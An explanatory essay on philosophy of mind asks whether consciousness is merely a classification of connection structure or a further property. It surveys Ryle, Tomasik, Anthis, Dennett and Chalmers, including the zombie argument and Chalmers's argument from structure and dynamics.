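# Is consciousness a kind of connection structure or a further property with effects of its own?

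## The question and the main positions

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a bad tooth. Few people doubt that experience depends closely on what happens in brains, but they disagree about what kind of fact it is that a system is conscious. On one view, the word "conscious" classifies a system by how its parts connect, much as "university" describes how some colleges and offices fit together, and there is no further ingredient to look for. On a rival view, consciousness is a further property that a complete account of the connections would leave out. People who hold this view disagree about whether the property has any effects.

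Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 52 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32 percent rejected it or leaned against it.

### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" refers to several things, and the philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished two that writers had often confused.

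A system or state has **phenomenal consciousness** if there is something it is like to be that system or to be in that state. When you bite into a piece of chocolate, for example, there is something the taste is like for you. The phrase "something it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Block admitted that he could not define the notion without circularity. One can only offer near-synonyms, such as "experience", and point to examples.

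**Access consciousness** is information being available to a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. For example, when you see on the clock that it is ten to nine, you can work out that you will miss the bus, tell somebody so, or run.

Experience and access usually occur together, but Block thought they could separate. Suppose you are deep in conversation and realise at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, you experienced the noise all along, but the information became available for reasoning and speech only at noon. Block knew of no actual example of the opposite case, access without visual experience, so he imagined one based on blindsight. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet some of them guess well when an experimenter makes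 them choose between an X and an O. Block's imagined patient would need no prompting, because it would simply occur to the patient that there was an X, the way some people just know which way is north.

The distinction matters for any claim about what consciousness does. Access consciousness affects behaviour more or less by definition, since it consists in information being available to guide action. Crediting experience with the same function requires further evidence. The dispute over structure is about experience, so from here on the unqualified word "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness.

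### What a connection structure is

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, use the example of a tollbooth that raises its barrier after receiving eight quarters, a machine small enough to follow by hand. The tollbooth can be described at several levels of detail.

The **input-output function** gives the machine's outputs for each sequence of inputs, regardless of what happens inside. Here, the function is simply that every eighth coin raises the barrier.

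The **algorithm** is the series of steps by which the machine produces its output, whatever parts carry them out. Hanson and Walker's tollbooth has eight memory states, A to H. Each coin moves it to the next state, and the barrier rises when it returns to A. A tollbooth with sixteen states that raised the barrier twice per round would look the same to every driver but follow a different algorithm. The philosopher Hilary Putnam once proposed describing minds at this level. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) describes his proposal as the view that a creature with a mind is a machine whose whole operation could be written as a table of rules, which gives the next state and the output for each combination of current state and input.

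The **connection structure** is which parts act on which others, and by what rule. The tollbooth needs parts to have one, so we give it three switches, each on (1) or off (0). The switches have eight combinations, one for each memory state, but the algorithm doesn't determine which combination stands for which state. Here are two ways to assign them.

| Coins since the barrier last rose | Ordinary binary | Gray code |
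|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 001 | 001 |
| 2 | 010 | 011 |
| 3 | 011 | 010 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 |
| 5 | 101 | 111 |
| 6 | 110 | 101 |
| 7 | 111 | 100 |

In ordinary binary, the right-hand switch flips with every coin. The middle switch flips if the right-hand one is on, and the left-hand switch flips if both of the others are on. Each switch holds its own setting between coins, but influence between switches runs only from right to left. Such a network is **feedforward**, meaning that signals never return to a part they have passed.

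Gray code is a way of counting in which only one switch changes at a time. This requires the right-hand switch to be on after the next coin if the other two currently match, and off if they differ. The other two also depend on the right-hand switch, so influence runs in loops and the network is **recurrent**. The two machines have the same input-output function, and even the same algorithm, but their connection structures differ. Hanson and Walker made a similar pair. They happened to get a circuit with feedback when they assigned the combinations at random, and got one without feedback by assigning them carefully.

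One could also ask, at a lower level, which electronic gates implement the rules. Hanson and Walker reserve the phrase "causal structure" for that lowest level. Here it has a looser meaning, the same as connection structure. In a brain, the parts would be neurons, and the rules would govern how the firing of some changes the firing of others.

The claim that consciousness "is just structure" means different things depending on which of these descriptions it refers to. Someone who follows Putnam and defines structure by the algorithm has to treat the two tollbooths alike, but someone who defines it by the connections can treat them differently.

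### Two questions

The dispute contains two questions: whether consciousness is anything over and above structure, and whether it affects what the system does. *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness* (Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) also separates them. Its seven questions for any theory include how the theory accounts for subjective experience and, separately, whether consciousness has causal efficacy.

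Philosophers usually make "over and above" precise using **supervenience**. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The total value of the coins in your pocket supervenes on which coins are there, because the total cannot change unless the coins do. But the coins can change without changing the total, as when you swap a quarter for two dimes and a nickel. Likewise, if consciousness supervenes on the brain, experience cannot change without some change in the brain, though many changes in the brain may leave experience as it was.

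The word "cannot" may mean only that the laws of nature rule something out, as they rule out travel faster than light, or it may mean that the thing would be impossible whatever the laws were. Mørch illustrates the stronger meaning with Michelangelo's David: if the statue is nothing but marble in a certain shape, then no change in the laws of nature could give you that marble in that shape without the statue. The distinction matters because a person can hold that the laws of nature make experience depend on the brain without exception, and still deny that the brain facts guarantee experience in the way the shaped marble guarantees the statue.

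**Physicalism** is the view that the physical facts, including facts about structure, necessitate all the facts about consciousness. "Physical" is hard to define because today's physics is incomplete and probably wrong in places, while a future physics might contain anything, even souls. Mørch provisionally defines the physical as whatever a completed physics would describe, provided that this physics is roughly continuous with ours and does not take consciousness as fundamental.

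Physicalism is broader than the claim that consciousness is a matter of structure. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, who revived physicalism in the 1950s, identified experiences with processes in the brain. Someone who agrees with them may think that the brain's biological material matters as well as its arrangement. Functionalists such as Putnam think that other material would do just as well if it played the same causal role.

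**Property dualism** is the view that consciousness is a property of physical systems that the physical facts do not necessitate. It claims less than Descartes's dualism, which held that the mind is a separate thing. A property dualist can say that the brain is the only thing in the skull but has two basic kinds of properties. Some illustrate the view with a **zombie**, a being physically identical to a conscious one but without experience.

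Dualists then have to say whether consciousness has physical effects. **Epiphenomenalism** is the view that physical events cause consciousness but consciousness has no physical effects. When a person touches a hot stove, the brain causes both the pain and the movement of the hand, and the pain plays no part in causing the movement. **Interactionism** is the view that non-physical consciousness affects physical events, so the hand might not have moved without the pain. Interactionists therefore have to reject **causal closure**, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.

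### The positions

Putting the two questions together gives four main positions.

| What consciousness is | Anything over and above structure? | Does it affect behaviour? | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classification of structure | No | Yes, in that the structures so classified do | Reducing Suffering; Daniel Dennett, on a common reading |
| A property identical with a structure | No | Yes, it has the effects the structure has | Integrated information theory; Place and Smart, with a brain process in place of a structure |
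| A further property without effects | Yes | No | Frank Jackson in 1982 |
| A further property with effects | Yes | Yes | Descartes; John Eccles and Karl Popper |

The top two rows both deny that consciousness is anything extra, but they differ over what remains open once we know everything about how a system works. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving Confusion about Consciousness*, an essay written out of concern for which beings can suffer, calls consciousness a "definitional category into which we classify minds". On this view, asking whether a digital mind is really conscious is like asking whether a flat rock that picnickers eat off is really a table. We already know the facts about the rock and only have to decide how to use the word. With minds, this author thinks we also have to decide which ones to care about. On the identity view, the question has a right answer. **Integrated information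 theory (IIT)**, for instance, identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure that a system specifies for itself, and whether a given machine has such a structure can't be settled by definition.

In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, David Chalmers (2002) draws a related distinction among physicalists. Those he calls type-A materialists, including Dennett and Gilbert Ryle, hold that once we have explained how a system discriminates, reports and controls its behaviour, nothing about consciousness is left to explain. Type-B materialists accept that we cannot deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts, but still hold that experience is itself physical. These positions match the table only roughly, because some type-A materialists would rather say that consciousness does not exist than that the word classifies structures. Chalmers regards this difference as terminological.

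Jackson was a dualist but later became a physicalist. Chalmers thinks the physicalist views are mistaken and finds some promise in each of the main alternatives.

The table is not complete. Mørch describes a form of dualism in which an experience and a brain state are each enough to cause the same action, as two simultaneous gunshots might each be enough to kill. She calls this overdetermination, and few people defend it. Panpsychism also fits the table badly. Panpsychists think that even fundamental particles may have simple forms of experience, often because they see the mental and the physical as two complementary sides of one kind of stuff.

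### Why an answer to one question does not settle the other

Whether consciousness is something beyond structure and whether it affects what we do are separate questions. Consciousness could be just structure and still affect what we do, so its having effects would not show that it is a separate force. The Reducing Suffering essay denies that there is anything extra, but holds that the operations we call conscious send signals to the mouth, which says "That feels like something." Epiphenomenalists hold that the feeling is real and extra but plays no part in moving the mouth.

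The phrase "consciousness has effects" is also ambiguous, as Barnden points out in *Causal-Pattern Theories of Consciousness*. It may mean that a conscious process has effects, or that the process has them because it is conscious. If a brick that was somebody's birthday present goes through a window, the present broke the window, but not because it was a present. Similarly, a brain process could guide what a person does all day while its being conscious contributed nothing. Barnden adds that natural selection would work the same way in both cases. If certain physical conditions are necessary and sufficient for consciousness and help an animal survive, consciousness will spread along with them, whether or not it has any effects itself.

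Consciousness could make a difference even if something else could do the same job. Block compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. The computer will not work normally without its water, but an electrical computer could run the same computation without any.

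## Consciousness as a classification of connection structure

A word can be meaningful without naming an extra ingredient. In *Descartes' myth*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) imagined a foreigner who tours the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Somebody has to explain that the university is the way the places he has seen fit and work together, not another institution alongside them.

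Ryle called this a **category mistake**, which means treating something as if it belonged to a different logical type. A child makes the same mistake if she watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of an army division march past and then asks when the division is coming. One way to spot the mistake is to check whether the words make sense together in a list. It makes no sense to say that someone bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves when the pair is just those two gloves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle thought that sentences containing such a mistake were absurd rather than false, even if they were grammatical.

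Ryle accused Descartes of making this mistake about the mind. Descartes accepted that mechanics explained how bodies move, but he could not accept that a human being was only a complicated machine. Words like "thinking" and "choosing" did not seem to describe mechanical processes, so he concluded that they described processes of another kind, which somehow move the body. Ryle called this view "the Ghost in the Machine". He accepted that mental processes such as doing long division occur, but he denied that they can be listed alongside bodily processes as further items of the same sort.

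Ryle's visitor to Oxford has all the facts but is still looking for a missing item. People who puzzle over consciousness may or may not be in his position, and Ryle acknowledged that he still had to prove his charge against Descartes. Ryle's examples of mental processes, long division and making a joke, are things people do, so they are easier to see as organised activity than a toothache is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, property dualism still has defenders, although Descartes's separate mental substance has largely gone out of favour.

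Ryle's example also doesn't address borderline cases, because Oxford is a university by any reasonable standard. Someone could agree with Ryle that consciousness isn't an extra item and still think that every system either has the right organisation or lacks it. Showing that we choose where to draw the border requires a further argument.

### Categories people draw and categories they discover

Brian Tomasik takes that further step in the Reducing Suffering essay. His comparison between a digital mind and a flat rock at a picnic treats concepts as clusters in a space where each object's features determine its position, so that similar objects lie close together. "Table" names one such cluster. A dining table lies near the middle and the picnic rock somewhere towards the edge, but nothing in the space marks where the cluster ends. Tomasik thinks that "conscious" names a cluster too. He accepts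 that on this picture everything resembles a conscious mind to some tiny degree, just as an atom slightly resembles a table, since both have mass and you can stack both.

He makes fun of the search for anything more through an invented character, Alice. She is certain that the thing in her dining room is a table, but she can't see why legs and a flat top should add up to tableness. She can even imagine an object with legs and a flat top, which people eat off, that still isn't a table. Her friend suggests that her brain produces a strong "table" response to the object, and that she has mistaken this response for something extra in the object.

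Some objects really do have legs and flat tops, and a word for them is useful, but people decide which objects count as tables. The same is true of planets. In 2006, astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They had learned a good deal about the outer solar system by then, but they could not have settled which definition to adopt by measuring Pluto.

Water is different, at least on the usual philosophical account. People once recognised water as the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. Chemists later discovered that it consists of H2O, which explains why it behaves as it does. A clear, drinkable liquid with some other composition would not be water, even if everyone who drank it thought it was. Philosophers call such a category a **natural kind**. Its members share an underlying nature that existed before anybody named them, and people can be wrong about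 which things have it.

Tomasik also compares consciousness with water, because he thinks neuroscience will explain the features of experience as chemistry explained the features of water. But he thinks what we call "water" is still partly a choice. We could call the explorers' liquid "water" or "water2", and the liquid would be the same. The word "jade" already covers two different minerals that look alike. Tomasik thinks functionalists and their physicalist opponents have much the same disagreement when they argue over whether a creature made of other material could be in pain. In his view, they are only choosing what the word "pain" covers, which doesn't change the facts about the creature.

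This plays down a difference between water and tables. Chemists found that what people already called water has a single composition, which gave them an obvious way to define it. No one has found a shared composition in tables. Whether consciousness is a category we draw or one we discover therefore depends partly on what scientists find in brains, and we can't learn the answer in advance by comparing consciousness to tables.

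### The argument from vagueness

Anthis (2022), in *Consciousness Semanticism*, tries to reach Tomasik's conclusion without relying on comparisons at all. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The usual definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like to be" something, are imprecise.
2. When people ask "Is this entity conscious?", they assume a precise property, which the entity has, lacks or has to some extent.
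3. A property exists only if someone with all the relevant knowledge and power could sort things by whether, and how far, they have it.
4. Nobody could sort things in this way with an imprecise definition.
5. Therefore consciousness, understood as the property people are asking about, does not exist.

The third step mentions unlimited knowledge to rule out poor instruments as the source of the problem. Engineers might build a sophisticated artificial intelligence and understand every detail of its workings. Anthis asks what they would then check to find out whether it was conscious, and thinks the usual definitions give them nothing to check.

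The conclusion is less dramatic than it sounds, because by the standard in step 3, wetness, brightness and baldness don't exist either, as Anthis accepts. Readers who dislike this definition of existence can take the question to be whether consciousness is "vaguer than we make it out to be". But a vague word can still have clear cases. The sun is bright and a man with no hair is bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. Vagueness alone would leave us without an answer about some creatures in the middle, but we could still say that you are conscious and a brick isn't.

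Step 4 is harder to assess. Anthis supports it with an invented word. Suppose I show you a page of circles, triangles and squiggles, point to one and say, "That is a baltad." You can't sort the other shapes into baltads and non-baltads, and if I have no definition in mind, more examples won't help. But the people who first talked about water didn't define it in terms of hydrogen. They pointed to samples, which turned out to have something important in common. An imprecise definition can therefore pick out a precise kind if the samples share a hidden nature. The baltad example excludes this possibility because arbitrary shapes on a page share no such nature.

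The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes defining consciousness by example. One list contains sensory experiences, vivid emotions and dreams, and the other contains the release of growth hormone and knowledge you aren't currently using. Consciousness is then the most obvious feature that everything on the first list has and everything on the second lacks. Schwitzgebel hopes that such a feature exists. Tomasik agrees that something may well separate the lists in human beings, perhaps that the brain broadcasts some signals widely and keeps others local. But he worries about applying the definition beyond human beings. A computer taught to tell deciduous trees from evergreens might classify a dandelion as one or the other, but you would have little reason to trust its answer.

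Anthis thinks one kind of discovery would make the vagueness of the word "conscious" hardly matter, though the word would still be vague in principle. In this scenario, all conscious adults turn out to share a particular circuit. When researchers switch it off, people report that everything is the same except that it no longer feels like anything to be them. When engineers install it in an artificial intelligence, the machine begins to report experiences, and no other circuit has this effect. Anthis considers such a discovery extremely unlikely, but that is a prediction about brains and machines, which no analysis of the word "conscious" can support.

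We also can't tell from vagueness whether consciousness is anything more than structure. Anthis says that the argument doesn't depend on physicalism, because if scientists discovered non-physical phenomena in the mind, we would still have to decide which of them to call conscious. A property dualist could therefore accept that the word is vague. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Anthis quotes, says that there is nothing vague about how it is for an octopus. He thinks the vagueness lies in our concepts, which may not be precise enough to settle whether the octopus's state counts as pain.

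### What depends on the kind of category

If consciousness is a discovered category, there is an answer to whether an octopus is conscious, although perhaps nobody will ever find it. You could reasonably be 70 percent confident that it is. If consciousness is a drawn category, Anthis thinks the question combines two others: what mental capacities the octopus has, and which capacities we want to count as consciousness. Biologists can investigate the octopus's capacities, but we have to decide which ones count. Anthis therefore regards "There is a 10% chance that this computer program is conscious" as incoherent. Similarly, biologists know that a virus can reproduce only inside a host, and they study how it works without assigning a probability to its being alive.

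The decision includes whether to classify a system by its connections, its algorithm or its outward behaviour. Tomasik considers behaviour as well as connections. When his friend Adriano Mannino asked what would follow if Mannino's skull turned out to be empty, Tomasik replied that he would still call Mannino conscious, in a different way, as long as Mannino kept acting like himself.

Whether consciousness is a discovered or a drawn category also affects how a theory of consciousness can be wrong. Global workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Both sides can agree that the theory fails if experiments show that the brain does no such broadcasting, or that people report things that it never broadcasts. If consciousness is a discovered category, the theory could still be mistaken even if all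 its claims about the brain are true, because broadcasting might merely accompany consciousness. This further mistake is impossible if the category is drawn. Anthis says that the success of a theory would be "a semantic decision, not an objective discovery".

Tomasik compares Φ, integrated information theory's measure of the amount of consciousness, to the S-shaped curve that biologists use to describe how a rabbit population grows. The curve fits the totals well but leaves out courtship, birth and the care of the young. It also fits the spread of a rumour, so fitting the curve doesn't show that something reproduces as rabbits do. Tomasik thinks Φ may track something worth caring about, but he wants to know the steps by which a brain comes to say "Wow, I'm conscious." Supporters of the theory can answer that it is a claim about what experience is, so Φ may leave out the steps leading to speech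 without leaving out any experience.

Moral status raises the most practical difficulty. Tomasik holds that minds matter if and only if they have conscious emotions, and for the purposes of his essay he defines a conscious emotion as whatever physical operations he cares about morally. This definition makes his claim trivial. You can't care about an insect because it is conscious if calling it conscious already means that you care. Mannino also argued that if "pain" is only a label, someone who swaps the labels "pain" and "pleasure" doesn't disagree with us about anything. Tomasik answered that the words carry moral demands, so people who argue over what to call pain are also arguing over how to respond to it. He agreed that the dispute would be trivial without the ethics.

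He also argues that if physicists found a special pain particle, we would still have to decide whether to care about it. That seems right, but if there were such a particle, a person who already cared about pain could be wrong about who was in pain, and could find out. On Tomasik's view, such a person can be wrong about how an insect's nervous system works, but once they know that, only the decision is left.

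A category can matter morally even if people chose where to draw its boundary. Legislators could have set the age of adulthood at nineteen instead of eighteen, but they had reasons to choose an age in that region, because people's judgement tends to improve as they grow up. The category gets its moral importance from that maturity. If consciousness is also a category whose boundary we choose, our obligations to animals would have to rest on the capacities that led us to draw the boundary where we did. Anthis lists reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour, mood-like states, complexity and integration, and cites evidence that honeybees have mood-like states. Anthis expects this view to make people more concerned about insects and simple machines, because they would look for the capacities they cared about and give less weight to an animal's strange appearance or evolutionary distance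 from us.

### The objection from one's own experience

Pluto stopped counting as a planet when astronomers changed the definition, but a toothache would still hurt however we defined pain. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, a later essay on Ryle's book, contrasts our minds, which we seem to know from the inside, with a banking system, which has no inside to know. Mannino used this inside knowledge to define pain, saying that he knew what pain was because he sometimes had it, and that *this* was what he meant by the word.

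Tomasik can agree that you are pointing to something when you point to your toothache, just as Pluto still exists after the vote to reclassify it. He denies that pointing defines a category. You could define an electron by pointing to one, because all electrons are physically alike. But minds differ in many ways, so if "conscious" meant exactly *this*, no mind even slightly different from yours would qualify. To include other people, you have to say how similar they must be, and in what respects. Anthis likewise separates consciousness as self-reference, the bare act of pointing to your own experience, from consciousness as a property that many beings might share. Introspection gives you the first, but it can't show you that your state and a bat's belong to the same kind.

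Even in your own case, it can be hard to tell what is conscious and what isn't. Anthis asks whether the sense of balance is a conscious experience. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether you consciously feel your feet in your shoes while thinking about something else.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that looking inward reveals what all conscious beings have in common. It is a weaker answer to someone who claims only that the toothache has a certain feel, and that a complete account of the nerves would leave the feel out. Once you know the rock's shape and what people do with it, there is nothing more to learn about whether it is a table, but this objector thinks there is more to learn about the toothache even after you know everything about the nerves. Anthis replies that our intuitions about deep questions like this are unreliable, and that things would seem just the same to us if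 consciousness did not exist as a property. That reply is about a property shared by all conscious beings, so it doesn't address the objector's claim about one toothache.

A person could accept the classification view and reject illusionism, or the reverse. Illusionists hold that introspection misleads us into thinking experience has features it doesn't have, while the classification view is about what the word "conscious" covers. An illusionist might think there is an exact answer to which creatures are under the illusion, and someone who trusts introspection completely might think there is no exact answer to whether snails are conscious. Anthis accepts the label "illusionist" but regards much of the argument over whether we have consciousness or only seem to have it as verbal, because it depends on whether you define experience so that seeming to have it is already having it.

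### The comparison with vitalism

The thought that an account of the nerves would leave something out is close to what David Chalmers calls the **hard problem** of consciousness. In *Facing Up to the Problem* (1995), he asked why physical processing should give rise to "a rich inner life at all". He contrasted this with what he called the easy problems, such as explaining how we discriminate between stimuli or report our mental states. These are hard in practice, but researchers know that finding a mechanism that performs the function would solve them.

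Dennett, in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, replied with an imaginary vitalist, who believes that living things contain more than their physical and chemical processes. The vitalist tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems of life. The hard problem, the vitalist says, is life itself, since we can imagine something that does all those things and isn't alive. Most of us would say that the vitalist is confused, because being alive just is doing that sort of thing. Dennett thinks people who believe in the hard problem of consciousness are confused in the same way. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, explains that the comparison is attractive because, if it holds, we can hope for a physicalist account of the mind as satisfying as biology's account of life.

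Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, answered that the comparison gets vitalism wrong. Vitalists doubted that a merely physical system could perform functions as complicated as reproduction. They didn't ask why life accompanied those functions, so biologists answered their question by explaining the functions. With consciousness, Chalmers says, experience needs explaining as well as functions such as discrimination and report. He gives similar answers to comparisons with heat and light. If a physicist's account of heat seems to leave anything out, it is what hotness feels like, which is again a question about consciousness.

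Dennett denies that anything is left over in the case of consciousness either. He is impressed by his mind's delight in some things and dismay at others, its sinking feelings of foreboding, and how a vivid memory of someone's death can move him to tears. He regards all of these as functions, or as dispositions to perform them. Without them, he says, all that remains is some people's odd conviction that there is a residue with no power to move, delight or annoy us. He adds that if conviction alone were enough, we might as well argue that some things are just plain cute and so make cuteness a basic property of physics, alongside mass and charge.

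Chalmers has two replies. The first uses an example from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. If you took away the hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour would be left, but that wouldn't make colour nothing but hue. So even if experience could not survive without the functions, it might still be more than the functions. The second reply is that experience is one of the things we set out to explain, whereas the vitalists introduced their life force as a hypothesis to explain something else. Experience therefore needs no independent evidence of the kind Dennett demands.

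The two philosophers agree about much of the history. Dennett calls his own vitalist imaginary, and he says the real vitalists had a serious project because they were trying to explain reproduction, metabolism and the like. If so, scientists defeated vitalism by answering a question about functions, and its defeat is not an example of removing a further question by explaining all the functions. The comparison is still useful as a warning. Dennett's vitalist is sure he can imagine something that does everything a living thing does without being alive, but his certainty is only weak support for his view.

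Chalmers admits that he too is making an assumption, namely that we are conscious in a sense that differs from any function, which Dennett disputes. Chalmers appeals to common opinion, saying that in informal surveys, even at Dennett's own university, a large majority thought that something more than functions needed explaining. Anthis cites later survey research by Rodrigo Díaz suggesting that most people don't think there is a hard problem. Informal surveys are weak evidence of what people in general believe, and in any case Dennett admits that his position is counterintuitive.

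The classification view is correct only if Dennett is right about this. If Chalmers is right, we could know every connection in an octopus's nervous system, agree on which connection structures to call conscious, and still not know whether the octopus feels anything.

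## The argument that consciousness is a further property

Chalmers thinks the question about the octopus would stay open because even a perfect reasoner couldn't deduce from the physical facts what it felt. He concludes that any feeling it has is something more than those facts. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he notes that several popular arguments for dualism follow this pattern. Their defenders start from an epistemic gap, which is that we can't deduce the truths about experience from the physical truths, and infer an ontological gap, which is that experience is something other than the physical processes. A physicalist can deny that the epistemic gap exists, or accept it and deny that it implies an ontological gap.

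### The zombie argument

Chalmers needs only the claim that zombies could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws. He does not think that any exist, and he thinks the laws of nature probably rule them out. Let P be the conjunction of all the microphysical truths about our universe, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that you are tasting coffee.

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
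2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, then it is possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is possible, then physicalism is false.
4. Therefore, physicalism is false.

Here, a statement is conceivable, or "ideally conceivable", if no amount of reasoning would uncover a contradiction in it. Someone who has never studied mathematics may think she can conceive of a largest prime number, but Euclid proved that there can't be one, so a largest prime isn't conceivable in this sense.

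Since Q can be any truth about experience, the argument doesn't depend on complete zombies. A physical duplicate of you that lacked only the taste of coffee, or one that saw blue where you see red, would be enough.

Premise 3 is the easiest to defend, because physicalism is the view that the physical facts necessitate the facts about experience. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that if God could have made all the physics of our world without any experience, then after making the physics he had to do something more to create experience.

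Dennett and other type-A materialists deny that zombies are conceivable. A zombie could tell stimuli apart, report its mental states and control its behaviour as well as you can, and they think being conscious is nothing more than having such abilities. They conclude that anyone who claims to conceive of a zombie hasn't thought the case through.

Anyone who gives this reply must accept Dennett's claim about the hard problem, that nothing about experience needs explaining once we have explained the functions. Chalmers thinks the arguments for that claim usually assume what they are supposed to prove. Georges Rey, for example, argues that we have no reason to believe in felt qualities because we don't need them to explain behaviour. This argument assumes that behaviour is all we have to explain.

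Chalmers is more interested in another strategy, which is to explain in physical terms why people believe they are conscious and then claim that nothing else needs explaining. He answers that such an explanation might remove other people's reasons for thinking you are conscious, since they rely on what you say and do, but not your own, because you don't learn that you have a headache by observing your behavior. However, your zombie twin would complain of a headache in the same words, which is a problem for Chalmers too.

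In *Uma Geografia das Posições em Filosofia da Mente*, a section of *The Conscious Mind* reissued under a Portuguese title, Chalmers (1996) admits that at about this point argument can no longer settle the disagreement. In his experience, almost a third of people accept a type-A view and do not change their minds, and he calls the result "a brute clash of intuitions". So premise 1 is not a neutral starting point. You will find a contradiction in the description of a zombie if you already think that "conscious" is a word for what a system can do, but not if you think it refers to a felt quality.

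Other physicalists think that zombies only seem conceivable because we don't know enough yet. Thomas Nagel suggested that we may be like the early Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. On this view, if we understood the brain properly, we would see that the idea of a zombie is incoherent, as the idea of a largest prime number is. This position is attractive because it takes the puzzle seriously and leaves its solution to science. But its defenders should be able to say what sort of discovery could help, and Chalmers has a general argument, described below, that no physical discovery could.

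### From what we can conceive to what is possible

Type-B materialists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They often compare consciousness with water. People could once conceive of water as something other than H2O, although nothing else could have been water. Perhaps experience is likewise a brain process, and we can conceive of one without the other only because nobody could discover the identity by reasoning alone.

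Chalmers replies that when we suppose water isn't H2O, we imagine a world in which the clear liquid in the lakes is some other substance, which philosophers call XYZ. Such a world is possible, and our only mistake is calling its liquid "water". A physicalist who wants to treat zombies in the same way has to find a similar mistake in our description of the zombie world. But while a liquid can look like water without being water, anything that feels like pain is pain. If we have correctly imagined a world where nothing feels like anything, we have imagined a world without consciousness.

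Chalmers's other reply is that the identity of water with H2O follows from the rest of physics. Given a complete microphysical description of the Earth, a perfect reasoner could work out which substance falls as rain and fills the lakes. A type-B materialist can't say the same about experience, because if we could deduce from physics that pain is some brain process, zombies would not be conceivable. Type-B materialists therefore have to treat the identity as a basic principle that follows from nothing else. Chalmers says that elsewhere in science only fundamental laws are basic in this way, and laws connect distinct things. He thinks that calling such a principle an identity assumes what the materialist needs to argue for.

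Physicalists have answered him in several ways. David Papineau says that identities never need explaining. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that we could deduce even the facts about water from microphysics. Others accept that experience is a special case and try to explain why by appealing to the distinctive concepts we use to think about our own experiences. Even if one of these answers succeeds, type-B materialists have to give up explaining consciousness the way biologists have explained genes.

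The case for such an unexplained necessity is stronger than Chalmers suggests when he says that the best reason to believe in it is that it saves physicalism. As Mørch explains, physicalists can point to evidence that conscious states depend entirely on brain states, and to evidence that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. If every physical effect has such a cause, experience apparently has to be physical to move a hand. A dualist can explain the dependence on the brain by laws of nature, so the case rests mostly on the causal argument. A physicalist who finds that argument convincing could reasonably accept one unexplained identity.

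The zombie argument also has a loophole, which Chalmers takes seriously. Bertrand Russell observed that physicists describe things by their relations and by what they tend to do. Mass, for instance, is a tendency to resist acceleration. Physicists don't tell us what, if anything, underlies this tendency. Perhaps the things they describe have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness. If so, when we think we are imagining a physical duplicate of our world without experience, we may be imagining a world with the same structure but a different inner nature, or none. Chalmers calls this position type-F monism, and in his most careful version of the zombie argument he concludes only that physicalism is false or type-F monism is true.

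The loophole doesn't help anyone who thinks that consciousness is just a connection structure. A type-F monist thinks consciousness depends on the inner nature of the things that are connected, and two worlds could share every connection but differ in that inner nature. Some philosophers would call this view a form of physicalism, but it still implies that a complete account of the connections leaves out consciousness.

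### Structure and dynamics

Chalmers's general reason for thinking that no physical discovery could close the epistemic gap is an argument about what physical descriptions contain.

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.
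4. Therefore, we cannot deduce truths about consciousness from physical descriptions.

Structure here means how things are arranged, either in space and time or in the more abstract spaces that physicists use, such as the range of values a quantity can take. A connection structure is one example. Dynamics means how the arrangement changes. If you had the full list of switches and rules for one of the tollbooths, you could deduce when its barrier rises and whether influence runs in loops, but these are also facts about structure and dynamics.

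The conclusion is about what we can deduce, so it establishes only an epistemic gap. To conclude that consciousness isn't physical, we would need the further premise that whatever we can't deduce from physical truths isn't physical. Type-B materialists would reject that premise for the reasons they give against the zombie argument. The argument still helps Chalmers, because it supports his claim that zombies would remain conceivable however much we learned.

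Someone might object to premise 1 because physics is unfinished. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced strange new structures and new dynamics, but nothing else. Physicists propose new properties to explain how things behave, so he sees no reason to expect a different kind of property in future. The one exception he allows is that physicists might end up appealing to consciousness itself, as some interpreters of quantum mechanics do. But then consciousness would be a basic part of the world, which is what the physicalist wanted to avoid. Russell's inner natures would also go beyond structure and dynamics, but nobody knows what they are like, or how the natures of countless particles could add up to a single person's experience.

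Chalmers argues that emergence is not a counterexample to premise 2. He agrees that chemistry emerges from physics and living things from chemistry, often in ways nobody would have predicted, but says that what emerges is always a more complicated arrangement or pattern of behaviour. If you knew where all the air molecules in a hurricane went, for example, you would know where the hurricane went.

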